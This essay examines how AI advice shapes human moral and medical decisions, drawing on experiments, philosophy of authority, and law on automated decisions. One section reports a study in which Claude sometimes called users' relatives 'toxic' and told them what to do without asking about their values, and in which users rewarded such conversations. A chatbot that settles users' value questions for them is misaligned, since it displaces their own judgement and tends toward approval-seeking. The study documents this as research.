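In both experiments, the researchers inferred the weights from patterns of choice and did not observe the weighing itself. Keswani and colleagues point out that moral judgements in such scenarios can be noisy and unstable. Noise can look like a change in weight. A person who answers half the questions at random will seem to give every fact less weight, and if something makes her answer more carefully, she will seem to give every fact more.

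This matters for the detention result. Green and Chen's model predicts the logarithm of the odds of detention from the estimated risk *r*, measured in units of 10 percentage points:

without the program's figures: −2.74 + 0.60*r*

with them: −3.88 + 0.87*r*

Participants are as likely to detain as to release when the sum is zero. That happens at a risk of about 46% in the first case and 45% in the second, so the tipping point hardly moved, but decisions divided more sharply around it. Green and Chen conclude that participants gave risk more weight relative to everything else, though participants may instead have applied much the same cut-off more consistently. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the figures merely made people more confident in their estimates.

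In the loans task, the same calculation gives a tipping point of about 69% without the figures and 52% with them, which looks much more like a change in how people weighed risk. But few applicants had estimated risks that high, so both numbers depend heavily on the shape of the model.

A different weakness of the loans result is that some of the deciders' apparent caution could be disbelief in the program. The participants who estimated risks earned a bonus for accuracy and the deciders did not, so the deciders may have taken less notice of the program. If they still thought an applicant had a 38% chance of defaulting, while the estimate used in place of their own was 24%, they would look more cautious than they were. Applicants whose estimated risk fell further also tended to do better in the decisions, so the deciders didn't ignore the program altogether.

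Professionals may respond to machine advice differently from online volunteers. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of American caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. But transcripts record only what people say, so the mid-range scores may have influenced the caseworkers without being mentioned. Green and Chen's participants changed how they treated risk without appearing to realise it.

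### Judging before seeing the output

In the kidney method, the transplant surgeon forms his own view before he sees the program's prediction. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this order protects people from a program's mistakes. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. They also saw an assessment from a supposed AI, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half saw the assessment before they judged, and the others saw it afterwards.

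Across the two experiments, incorrect assessments made people less accurate, particularly when the assessments came first. Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a program that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Officials see the program's assessment, then confirm or change it. According to figures Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend.

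A program's error can't affect a judgement made before the person sees it, so a harder test is whether people who judge first also do better once they have seen the output and can revise. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which they did. Participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested. Those who made a prediction, saw the program's, and then predicted again were the most accurate, ahead of people who saw the program's prediction first and people who never saw it.

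Buçinca and colleagues found something similar when they asked participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who answered before seeing it performed better and followed it less often, though they still sometimes followed it. Designers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can rely on the machine. Other versions make people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it.

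These safeguards have drawbacks. In the food experiment, which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published in 2021 as *To Trust or to Think*, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Staff at a hospital that installed one would probably complain, especially those who found it hardest to use well. Using one also takes time, which a doctor working alone at night may not have.

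More seriously, people who judge first may stick to their answer when they should change it. In another experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a program's prediction, knowing that the program was right 68% of the time. They adjusted their answers in only a minority of cases. A doctor who is right in 70 cases out of 100 gains nothing from consulting a program that is right in 80 if she always keeps her first answer. Judging first improves decisions only if people can tell which disagreements should make them reconsider.

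All these tasks had an answer key, or at least a set of statements that pointed one way. The case of the man on the ventilator has neither, so it would be hard to show that judging first makes the team's verdict more accurate. But its value for deliberation doesn't depend on accuracy. A doctor who has written down that the patient's pain matters most, and that his daughter's account of his wishes is weak evidence, has already weighed the case, whatever the program shows her next. If she then changes her mind, she can use her notes to see which consideration she now weighs differently. This works only if she takes the first judgement seriously, and a doctor who knows that a score will appear ten seconds later could type the first thing that comes to mind.

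### Different roles for the machine

Hospitals could also try to protect deliberation by limiting the machine's role. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, compared a machine that advises with one that decides unless a person objects. In their simulation, 428 participants operated drones in emergencies. In one version, toxic gas was spreading and a drone could take gas masks to only one place. A participant might have 30 seconds to choose between an 83% chance of saving 34 people and a 51% chance of saving 87. Each participant worked with a human expert and an AI expert. For some, both experts only made suggestions, while for others the expert's choice stood unless the participant vetoed it.

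The expert's role made no statistically significant difference to how often participants followed the expert. The result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.068), so it is weak evidence that the role doesn't matter. Participants trusted the human more on moral matters and the AI more on competence. At first they followed both about equally, but by the fourth decision 38% rejected the AI's option and 43% rejected the human's. They considered the AI much less responsible than the human expert, and assigned some responsibility to its programmers and sellers. They held themselves equally responsible with either expert.

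How often participants agreed with an expert is a poor measure of whether the advice changed how they weighed a case, because nobody made these decisions without an expert. In half the decisions the expert favoured the option most likely to succeed, and in the other half the one with the highest expected number of people saved. In the example above, that number is about 28 for the first option (0.83 × 34) and 44 for the second (0.51 × 87). A participant who ignored the experts and always chose the option most likely to succeed would have agreed with them about half the time, which is roughly how often participants agreed in the early decisions. The later rise in agreement is better evidence that some people came to rely on the experts, and it was larger for the AI.

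Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured effort and values more directly in *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming*. Twenty-one people with no medical background played a doctor in a pandemic with three intensive care beds, six ward beds and too many patients. They first worked alone, then in three other ways, in random order: taking advice from a program, dividing the patients with a program, and giving instructions to a program that handled every patient by itself.

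| Measure | Program advises | Person and program divide patients | Program decides after instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral burden that participants reported | Not significantly different from working alone | Not significantly different from working alone | Lower than in every other condition |
| Decisions that followed the ethical guidelines | More than when working alone | The most | Not significantly different from working alone |
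| Sense of control | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The first row mildly supports the first position. People who received advice found the choices about as burdensome as when they had no help, and the burden fell only when the program took over. The guideline results are harder to interpret because everyone worked alone first, so people may have followed the guidelines better with advice just because they had practised. The last row is a reason not to rely on people's own reports, since participants felt about as much in control when the program handled every patient as when they handled every patient themselves.

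Van den Bosch and colleagues also tried to measure whether participants' own values shaped their decisions. They asked each person whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed, then scored every decision as consistent with those answers, inconsistent or unrelated. The average score was close to zero in all four conditions, including the one in which people worked alone. Since the measure didn't detect the influence of people's values even when they decided alone, it can't show whether a program reduced that influence. The researchers blame their use of short abstract statements to elicit values.

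### Handing over value judgements in everyday use

Most people who ask a machine for moral advice do so in private, where no researcher varies the order or the role. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic led this study of its own product. Outsiders can't check the ratings against the conversations because the paper shows no raw user data.

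Researchers studying conversations with Claude looked for several problems, including users delegating moral judgements to the chatbot, which might lead them to judgements that don't reflect their own values. In some conversations, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user cared about. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem, which concerned false beliefs about reality rather than values, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people are perhaps most likely to want a verdict.

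Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what users valued beforehand or did afterward. For example, a user who asks whether her sister behaved badly may already have thought about it for a week. The actual harms they describe mainly involve users who acted on false beliefs or regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. One user who regretted a message said "it wasn't me".

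Some of the findings are unwelcome for a developer, which makes them a little easier to believe. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of approving ratings than usual. The proportion of such conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. If users prefer a chatbot that settles the question for them, a company that trains its chatbot on their approval will tend to produce what Landes and colleagues call authority machines. Hospitals that choose a program based on staff feedback could make the same mistake.

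### Skill over time

Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as a loss of power when people need that skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still get where she wants to go, so her loss doesn't count. Weighing a patient's wishes against his pain, however, seems to be a skill people need for these purposes, and it is the skill Vallor's argument about moral deskilling concerns.

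The best-known evidence that doctors can lose a skill to AI comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program to highlight possible growths during the examination. They compared examinations done without the program before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28% of these patients in the three months before and about 22% in the three months after. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall.

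The comparison with moral judgement is loose. Spotting a growth is a perceptual skill that doctors practise many times a week, while a hospital may see only a few hard ethical cases a month. Doctors might therefore lose moral skill more slowly, or have less of it to begin with. A decline would also be harder to detect, because moral errors can't be counted the way missed adenomas can.

There seems to be no comparable study of moral skill. The experiments on moral advice have been too short to show a decline from lack of practice, and they have mostly recorded verdicts. Lyu and colleagues found that people's judgements still differed two weeks after a conversation with a chatbot, but they did not measure how well people could reason about a new case.

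Such a study doesn't require agreement on the right verdicts. Researchers could give an advisory program to randomly chosen hospitals, then have doctors at hospitals with and without the program write up new cases unaided, at the start and a year later. Raters who didn't know which doctors had used the program could then check which considerations each doctor noticed and how much moral understanding, in Hills's sense, she showed. The study should report results for hospitals with no ethics committee separately from those where staff regularly argue about hard cases, because an improvement in the first group could hide a loss in the second.

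## Philosophical tests for telling an adviser from a decider

A hospital can ask today whether a program advises its staff or decides for them, though it may take years to find out whether the program erodes doctors' moral skills. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* (Lozano, 2026) quotes the Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina, who sees a "vast difference" between using intelligent systems to help with decisions and delegating important decisions to them. On a ward, it can be hard to tell which of the two is happening.

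Two hypothetical hospitals use the same program under the same policy, which calls the program advisory. Each has a patient like the man on the ventilator. At both, the program returns 0.36, a doctor signs an order to stop ventilation, and someone switches off the machine, so the records of the two decisions might be identical. At the discussing hospital, the team spends an hour on the man's pain, his daughter's account of his wishes and the score before following the program's recommendation. At the signing hospital, the doctor signs whatever the program recommends, as she has done all year.

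### Counsel and command

Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, complained that people confuse counsel with command because both can take the form "do this". Someone who commands gives no reason except his own will, while someone who counsels gives reasons based on the listener's benefit. A command can bind a person who has promised to obey, but counsel can't bind anyone, because a person who ignores it harms only himself. Counsel becomes a command if the listener promises to follow it.

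By this test, the program's outputs are commands only if someone has undertaken to follow them. If the doctors at the signing hospital had agreed in their contracts to follow its recommendations, the outputs would be commands, whatever the policy called them. They haven't, so the outputs are counsel at both hospitals, even after a year of unbroken compliance.

Hobbes's definitions don't fit a program perfectly, since a program has no will. Himma (2024) likewise holds in *The Nature of Authority* that only personal beings can issue authoritative instructions. If a contract made the score binding, the command would come from the managers who wrote the contract. Attributing it to them seems right, because they could also withdraw it.

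Hobbes's argument that counsel never binds, because those who ignore it harm only themselves, also fails in hospitals. A doctor who ignores good advice harms her patient, so she may have a duty to take the advice seriously even though nobody has ordered her to follow it.

The more serious problem is that people can hand over a decision without promising anything. Owens points out in *What is the problem with authority* that a patient who follows his doctor's advice has let the doctor decide for him, even though he has not obeyed a command. The doctor at the signing hospital seems to have let the program decide in the same way.

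Hobbes also described good counsel, and METHAD would do badly by his standards. He thought that a counsellor should make the consequences of an action evident by sound reasoning. He classed conclusions that rest only on examples or on the authority of books as "witnesses of fact, or of opinion", not as arguments about good and evil. METHAD's score comes from textbook cases and committee verdicts, so Hobbes's term for it would be a witness of opinion. He also advised rulers to hear their counsellors one at a time, so that the rulers could interrupt and object. Nobody can do that with a score such as 0.36.

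But Hobbes also thought that counsellors do some of the thinking for those they advise. He wrote that they serve a state in place of memory and "mental discourse", his term for a train of thought. So someone who accepts Hobbes's test can call METHAD only an adviser at both hospitals and still agree that it does some of their deliberating.

### How the output enters a person's reasoning

A different test depends on the role the output plays in the doctor's own reasoning, not on contracts. It comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose account of political authority Linda Zagzebski adapted to cover beliefs. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains their view before rejecting it. In their view, an authority gives people pre-emptive reasons, which replace their own reasons on a question. Zagzebski's example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires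 it. He knows that he is in a hurry and that a fine would be expensive, but neither fact plays any part in why he stops.

This test separates the two hospitals. The doctor who signs everything may know that the man is in pain and that his daughter wants to go on, but these facts affect her decision no more than the driver's hurry affects his. She treats the output as an authority. The team at the other hospital uses the score as advice, because they discuss it and weigh it alongside their other reasons.

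The test shows how the doctor treats the program, but not whether the program deserves that treatment. An entry on political authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a state that people generally obey, because many of them think it has authority, from a state that really has it.

Raz argued that treating a source as an authority is sometimes the best policy. Suppose that the doctor and the program disagree about 20 patients, and that the program is right about 14 of them and the doctor about 6. If she always follows the program, she is right 14 times. Suppose instead that she keeps weighing the cases herself but gives the program's verdict some extra weight, and that this makes her switch to its verdict in ten cases. If she is no better than chance at choosing which ten, she can expect to be right in seven of them and in three of the other ten. That makes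 ten correct decisions, four fewer than if she had always followed the program.

One of Lackey's two good replies is that the doctor could follow the program every time without letting it replace her reasons. She might weigh everything and find the output so strong a reason that it is always decisive. Two doctors could therefore sign the same 100 recommendations when only one had weighed each case, and nobody could tell from their decisions which one it was.

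The other reply is that she can get more than 14 cases right by following the program except when she knows it is wrong. If she spots two of its six mistakes, perhaps because a nurse typed in the wrong age, and follows it in the other 18 cases, she is right 16 times. But she can spot a mistake only by comparing the output with what she already knows about the patient, so she can't have set that knowledge aside.

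Zagzebski says that if a physician told someone to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, he could reasonably stop regarding the physician as an authority, because he trusts his own belief about the pills more. Lackey answers that this sounds like weighing the physician's word against his own belief. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of the authority view that is meant to escape Lackey's criticisms. The dispute is about how people ought to treat experts, but it also suggests a test of how they actually treat a program. One could show the doctor at the signing hospital a recommendation to operate on a fully competent woman who has refused surgery. If the doctor signs that too, her own reasons no longer affect what she signs.

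Lackey thinks people should always treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh. Juries are supposed to treat expert witnesses this way, and would have little to do if an expert could settle the matter. She also thinks experts should be able to answer questions about what they tell people. In her example, an oncologist called Matilda is away when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this on to the patient. She may well know it is true, but Lackey thinks she isn't in a position to assert it as his doctor, because she couldn't answer any questions about it.

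On this view, an adviser must be able to respond to questions and challenges. Lackey says that a hospital's ethics consultant needs to be reliable, but also to explain the issues clearly and listen to the family. METHAD can't answer questions, explain the issues or listen, so it isn't an adviser in Lackey's sense at either hospital. At the discussing hospital, its score is therefore evidence, much like a thermometer reading. At the signing hospital, the doctor who tells the daughter that stopping is right is in Matilda's position.

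Deference also comes in degrees. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) distinguishes treating an adviser as a "guru", to whom one defers completely, from treating her as a peer, whose conclusions get the same weight as one's own. Even deferring to a guru takes some thought, because it means, roughly, believing what the adviser would believe if she also had your extra evidence. A doctor who had promised the daughter to wait for her brother would have to ask what the program would have returned if the promise had been among its inputs. With METHAD, she would have to work that out alone. A doctor who copies every verdict skips this step, so she defers more crudely than Elga's account of complete deference allows.

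### Being given a moral role

One could also ask what job people have given the machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), distinguish being in a morally charged situation from being delegated a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt somebody, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and links the caller's breathing and speech patterns to the risk of a heart attack. The operator sees the result and decides what to do. Lives depend on the call, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins say Corti has no moral role, because the operator is still in charge and holds all the responsibility.

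That description fits an operator who listens to the caller and uses Corti's warning as one clue. It is less convincing if she sends an ambulance whenever Corti gives a warning and never otherwise. The test was supposed to establish whether she is still in charge, and her job title can't establish that. Corti's output is also only a prediction, whereas METHAD's is a recommendation.

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, two of the developers of MedEthEx, replied in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They accept the distinction but deny wanting machines to take over every role like the operator's. They recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics, for example. But they regard it as inevitable that machines working on their own will do things that matter ethically. They add that "moral role" is ambiguous, because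 a machine might make ethical decisions and act on them without having the qualities needed to be held responsible.

The same article contains an example of this ambiguity. Poulsen says that a therapy dog has been delegated a moral role, which is the opposite of what van Wynsberghe and Robbins meant. It helps to ask separately whether a machine does moral work and whether it bears moral responsibility. At both hospitals, METHAD does moral work because it weighs considerations, but it bears no moral responsibility.

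Fossa, another contributor, thinks delegation depends on the task. If a task calls for moral agency when people do it, giving it to an autonomous machine delegates a moral role, even if nobody meant to. Fossa was writing about machines that can work without supervision, but the point also applies to a single step in deliberation. Weighing pain against a patient's wishes is moral work when a committee does it, so a hospital that has a program do it has delegated a moral task. Unlike the signing hospital, the discussing hospital then does the task again itself.

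### Who gives way when they disagree

An influence test would give a hospital something to count, unlike the tests so far. Suppose staff write down a verdict on each of 100 patients before they see the program's output, and the program disagrees with them about 20. The hospital then records how often staff switch to the program's verdict. The table compares three invented groups of staff.

| Staff | First disagree with the program | Switch to its verdict | Agree with it in the end | Disagreements in which its verdict prevails |
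|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually give way | 20 | 18 | 98% | 90% |
| Usually hold firm | 20 | 5 | 85% | 25% |
| Rarely disagreed | 2 | 0 | 98% | 0% |

High agreement alone is weak evidence that staff defer to the program. Staff who usually keep their own judgment still end up agreeing with it 85% of the time, mostly because they agreed from the start. The last group reaches 98%, as high as the group that usually defers, although the program never changed anyone's mind. Agudo and colleagues' figure for Catalan prisons shows that officials rarely disagree with a risk program, but not how many would have disagreed if they had judged first.

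A high switch rate is better evidence of influence, but influence isn't always a fault. The doctor who corrected two of the program's mistakes and followed it in 18 other disagreements would appear in the first row. She used her own judgement in all 20 cases, and if the program was right about 14 of them, she could hardly have done better. Another doctor might switch 18 times because she dislikes disagreeing with the program. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to read what each doctor wrote about her switches and about the two cases in which she didn't switch.

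A low switch rate can also hide a problem. Staff might switch to the program's recommendation in only 5 of 20 disagreements, but all five might involve patients with no family to object. The program may have been deciding in those cases. Twenty disagreements is also a small sample, so the long-run switch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%.

The test doesn't work at the signing hospital, where it matters most, because the doctor there never forms a first verdict. If the hospital made her write one down, she would have to start weighing cases, which would change what the test was meant to measure. Managers could instead slip some invented cases with obviously bad recommendations into a training session and see how many she signed. A bad result would be alarming, but a good one would not be conclusive, because she might be more careful in a session than on the ward.

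### Freedom to depart

Both hospitals' policies let staff reject the program's advice, but a policy can allow this on paper and still make it very difficult in practice. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) gives three conditions for a doctor to keep her own judgement when using such a program. She needs enough information about the program and its outputs, the competence to fit those outputs into her decision, and a setting that allows her to depart from them when she has good reason. The article treats time as part of the setting, but a lack of time can also prevent her from meeting the other two conditions.

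A doctor who sees 0.36 can be informed without a full explanation of every output, but she should at least be able to find out how often the program disagrees with its labels and whether its training included patients like hers. A psychiatrist, for instance, would want to know how few mental health cases METHAD's makers had.

Competence includes noticing what the form left out and explaining a disagreement to the family. According to the article, a doctor who can't resolve a conflict between the program and a medical guideline may just present both to the patient and let him choose. That would respect his wishes in a sense, but it would leave him with a problem his doctor couldn't solve.

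Time can be the tightest limit on a person's ability to overrule a program. In a pandemic, a doctor might have two hours to sort eight patients. If following the program takes a minute per patient and departing from it takes half an hour of paperwork, she can depart from it three times at most. If she disagrees about five patients, the program will decide at least two of those cases, even though she still has the right to overrule it. In the replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Byford gives more extreme examples, such as self-driving cars and stock-trading algorithms, which work too fast for a person to make a considered decision.

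The penalties for rejecting advice don't have to be official. The article warns that, without solid legal protection, advice may turn into "quasi-commands" because doctors fear what a court would say if they departed from it and the patient died. It also reports that people who reject an AI's recommendation often have to produce far more and better evidence than went into the recommendation. Hobbes thought that a promise turns counsel into command, and fear can apparently have much the same effect even when no promise was made.

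These conditions show whether staff could depart from the advice, not whether they think about it. The doctor at the signing hospital may have plenty of time, good information and a supportive manager, and still sign everything. The team at the discussing hospital might talk for an hour, knowing that continuing treatment would need the medical director's approval and stopping would not. If the team would have continued treatment without that rule, their discussion didn't make the program an adviser.

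According to the article, a doctor's freedom matters because it usually helps her do what is best for the patient, not because it is valuable in itself, so a hospital could justifiably restrict it if something else served patients better.

### Who answers for the outcome

The person who has to answer for a decision is not necessarily the one who made it. One reason to separate the two comes from Bellenguez and colleagues, who argue that an algorithm can't be responsible because it is not autonomous, voluntary or conscious in the way that responsibility requires. If only a responsible being could be a decider, no program would ever decide anything, and people would count as making every decision in the signing hospital.

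Constantinescu and colleagues similarly argue in *Blame It on the AI?* (2022) that an artificial moral adviser can't be morally responsible, so its users can't pass their responsibility on to it. Using one may even increase a person's responsibility, because she then knows more about the circumstances in which she is acting. Hobbes made a comparable claim about human counsellors, writing that a ruler who asks for counsel is its author and so can't fairly punish the person who gave it.

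That seems right about a doctor who asks for advice and has time to consider it. It is less fair to one whose managers installed the program, gave her two minutes per patient and told her to sign. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, although she had little control over the system. Her signature on the order to stop makes her easy to blame and protects the people who set up the arrangement.

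Using a program can also leave no one taking responsibility for a difficult case. Bellenguez and colleagues think that some responsibility moves from a program's users to the analysts who design it. But analysts have to plan for the general case, while users know the exceptions, and each group may assume that the other will handle a difficult case. A designer might expect doctors to notice when a patient's capacity changes from hour to hour, while the doctors assume that the program allows for it.

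A fairer way to divide responsibility is to ask what each person could have changed. Suppose the program gives refusals too little weight and recommends operating on a competent woman who has said no, and the doctor signs. The designers are responsible for the weighting, and the doctor is responsible for ignoring a plain refusal, unless she had no real chance to read the notes, in which case her managers have to explain why. The Andersons would blame a machine's designers and builders for its unethical behaviour, while van Wynsberghe and Robbins put all the responsibility for an emergency call on the operator. Both views seem too simple for this case, because several people could have prevented the operation.

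### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to the two hospitals as first described, with the same policy and no promise to follow the program.

| Test | Discussing hospital | Signing hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone promised or been ordered to follow the output? (Hobbes) | No, so it is counsel | No, so it is counsel |
| Does the output replace the doctor's own reasons? (Raz) | No | Yes |
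| Can the program answer questions about its advice? (Lackey) | No | No |
| Does the program do moral work? | Yes, and the team repeats it | Yes, and nobody repeats it |
| Does its verdict usually prevail in disagreements? | Unknown until someone counts | Staff form no first verdict to compare |
| Could staff depart from it? | Depends on time, information, competence and penalties | Depends on the same things |

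The tests give different results partly because they address different questions. The doctor at the signing hospital is the decider under Hobbes's test, because she has the right to make the final decision, but not under Raz's, because her reasons don't settle the matter. Raz's test is more useful for judging whether advice automates moral deliberation, since a doctor can make the final decision without thinking about it. But nobody else can see her reasoning, so in practice a hospital would also need the influence test and some deliberately bad recommendations.

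Whether the doctor may overrule the program is close to a yes-or-no matter, and the law has to draw a line of this kind somewhere. Most of the other differences between an adviser and a decider are matters of degree. Staff can give way in 25% of disagreements or in 90%, and departing from the advice can take them a minute or an afternoon. The program can also replace only some of a doctor's own reasons. She might let the score stand in for her own weighing of pain against the chance of recovery, and still decide for herself whether her promise to the daughter outweighs it. The program's role can also change between noon, when a committee is in the room, and three in the morning, when one doctor is alone. A single figure for the whole hospital would hide that change, so the influence test should include a separate figure for night shifts.

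## How the law separates advice from decision

Courts and lawmakers have had to draw a line between advice and decision, because a judge can't rule on a complaint by saying that a program decides to some degree. They have done so mostly for programs that predict crime, debt or performance at work, not for programs that give moral advice. A hypothetical triage score helps to compare where they have drawn the line.

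A company sells a hospital's emergency department a program that scores every arriving patient from 0 to 100 for urgency. Patients who score 70 or more see a doctor at once, and the others wait. The doctor in charge confirms each result and may move anyone up or down, but she moves only 2 patients in 100. One evening, a woman with stomach pain scores 41 and waits five hours.

### Wisconsin: a factor, but not the determining one

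Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

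In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS risk scores at his sentencing had violated his right to due process. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated its workings as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how it had weighed the facts about him. The scores also described groups of similar offenders, not him in particular. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may consider them when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but may not treat them as the determinative factor. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017.

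These limits are hard to keep apart in practice because a judge who decides that an offender can't live safely in the community will usually send him to prison. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to make the line clearer by saying that a court may "consider" a score, meaning observe it and weigh it along with everything else, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. She complained that the majority had sometimes used the two words interchangeably.

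The main evidence that the scores had not determined Loomis's sentence came from the judge who imposed it. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, which had only reinforced what the other factors suggested. That is a sensible way to use advice, as when the doctor compares 0.36 with her own total and feels a little surer. But the judge was saying in hindsight what he would have done without the scores, and Green and Chen's participants gave risk more weight without seeming to notice.

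The requirement of independent support doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the facts would justify either probation or prison, and a judge who can't choose between them settles on prison because of a high score. The seriousness of the crime and the offender's record still support prison independently, so the judge can write an explanation that meets the requirement. Yet without the score, the offender might have received probation. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica, in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that other things being equal, a high score will make it much less likely that someone avoids prison or gets the minimum sentence.

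Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, would have gone further and required judges to explain on the record the program's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the person they were sentencing. She noted that the justices got few answers when they asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked. Her colleagues had nevertheless refused, without giving a reason, to let Northpointe file a brief about it.

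Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with programs like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the program doesn't take into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted this figure with approval but set no similar expectation for judges.

### Europe: when the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. On a simple reading, any organisation could avoid the article by having an employee approve each result.

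A case about credit scores tested that reading. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only sent information to its clients and that they made the decisions, in effect claiming to be an adviser.

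The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, meaning that it used personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The judges found the effect significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in this way.

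Whether the process was solely automated depends on what counts as the decision. If it is the bank's refusal, an employee may have taken part in it, which makes the process hard to call solely automated. If it is the score, the employee comes in too late to take part, and what she does matters only as evidence of how much the score affects the applicant. A later human step therefore doesn't automatically turn an output into advice.

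The judges also had a practical reason for treating the score as the decision. Article 22 decisions give the person affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had made the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ that information, and the bank generally couldn't have done so because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated scores. Two organisations could then have avoided a duty that a single organisation would have had if it did both the scoring and the lending. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

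This reasoning suits the triage company, which also sells scores to someone else. Whether it suits a hospital that builds its own program is less clear, because the hospital would both owe the patient an explanation and be able to give one. The judgment also leaves open what counts as "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges took their description of the banks' behaviour from the German court. A commentary on Mondaq asks what the phrase means in practice and how anyone could recognise it.

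The finding about banks concerned only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score but look carefully at everyone with a high one, so the same program could decide for some applicants and advise on others. There might be a similar difference within the doctor's 2%. If she moves a few high-scoring patients down but never moves a low-scoring patient up, the program decides for the woman with stomach pain in a way that it doesn't for a man who scores 85.

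### The AI Act: influence on the outcome

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates programs before anyone uses them, so its rules depend largely on a program's intended purpose. An annex lists sensitive uses, including emergency triage of patients, and programs for these uses normally count as high-risk. Their makers must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight.

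A maker can avoid this classification if the program poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6*, in a version from before amendments in July 2026, limits the exception to four kinds of task. Recital 53, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reprints, gives examples of each:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
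- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing files.

The exception for checking earlier decisions resembles the kidney method, in which the surgeon makes his own judgment before he sees a prediction. A program that checked the doctor's completed triage decisions for oddities might qualify for this exception, but one that ranked the patients before she saw them would not.

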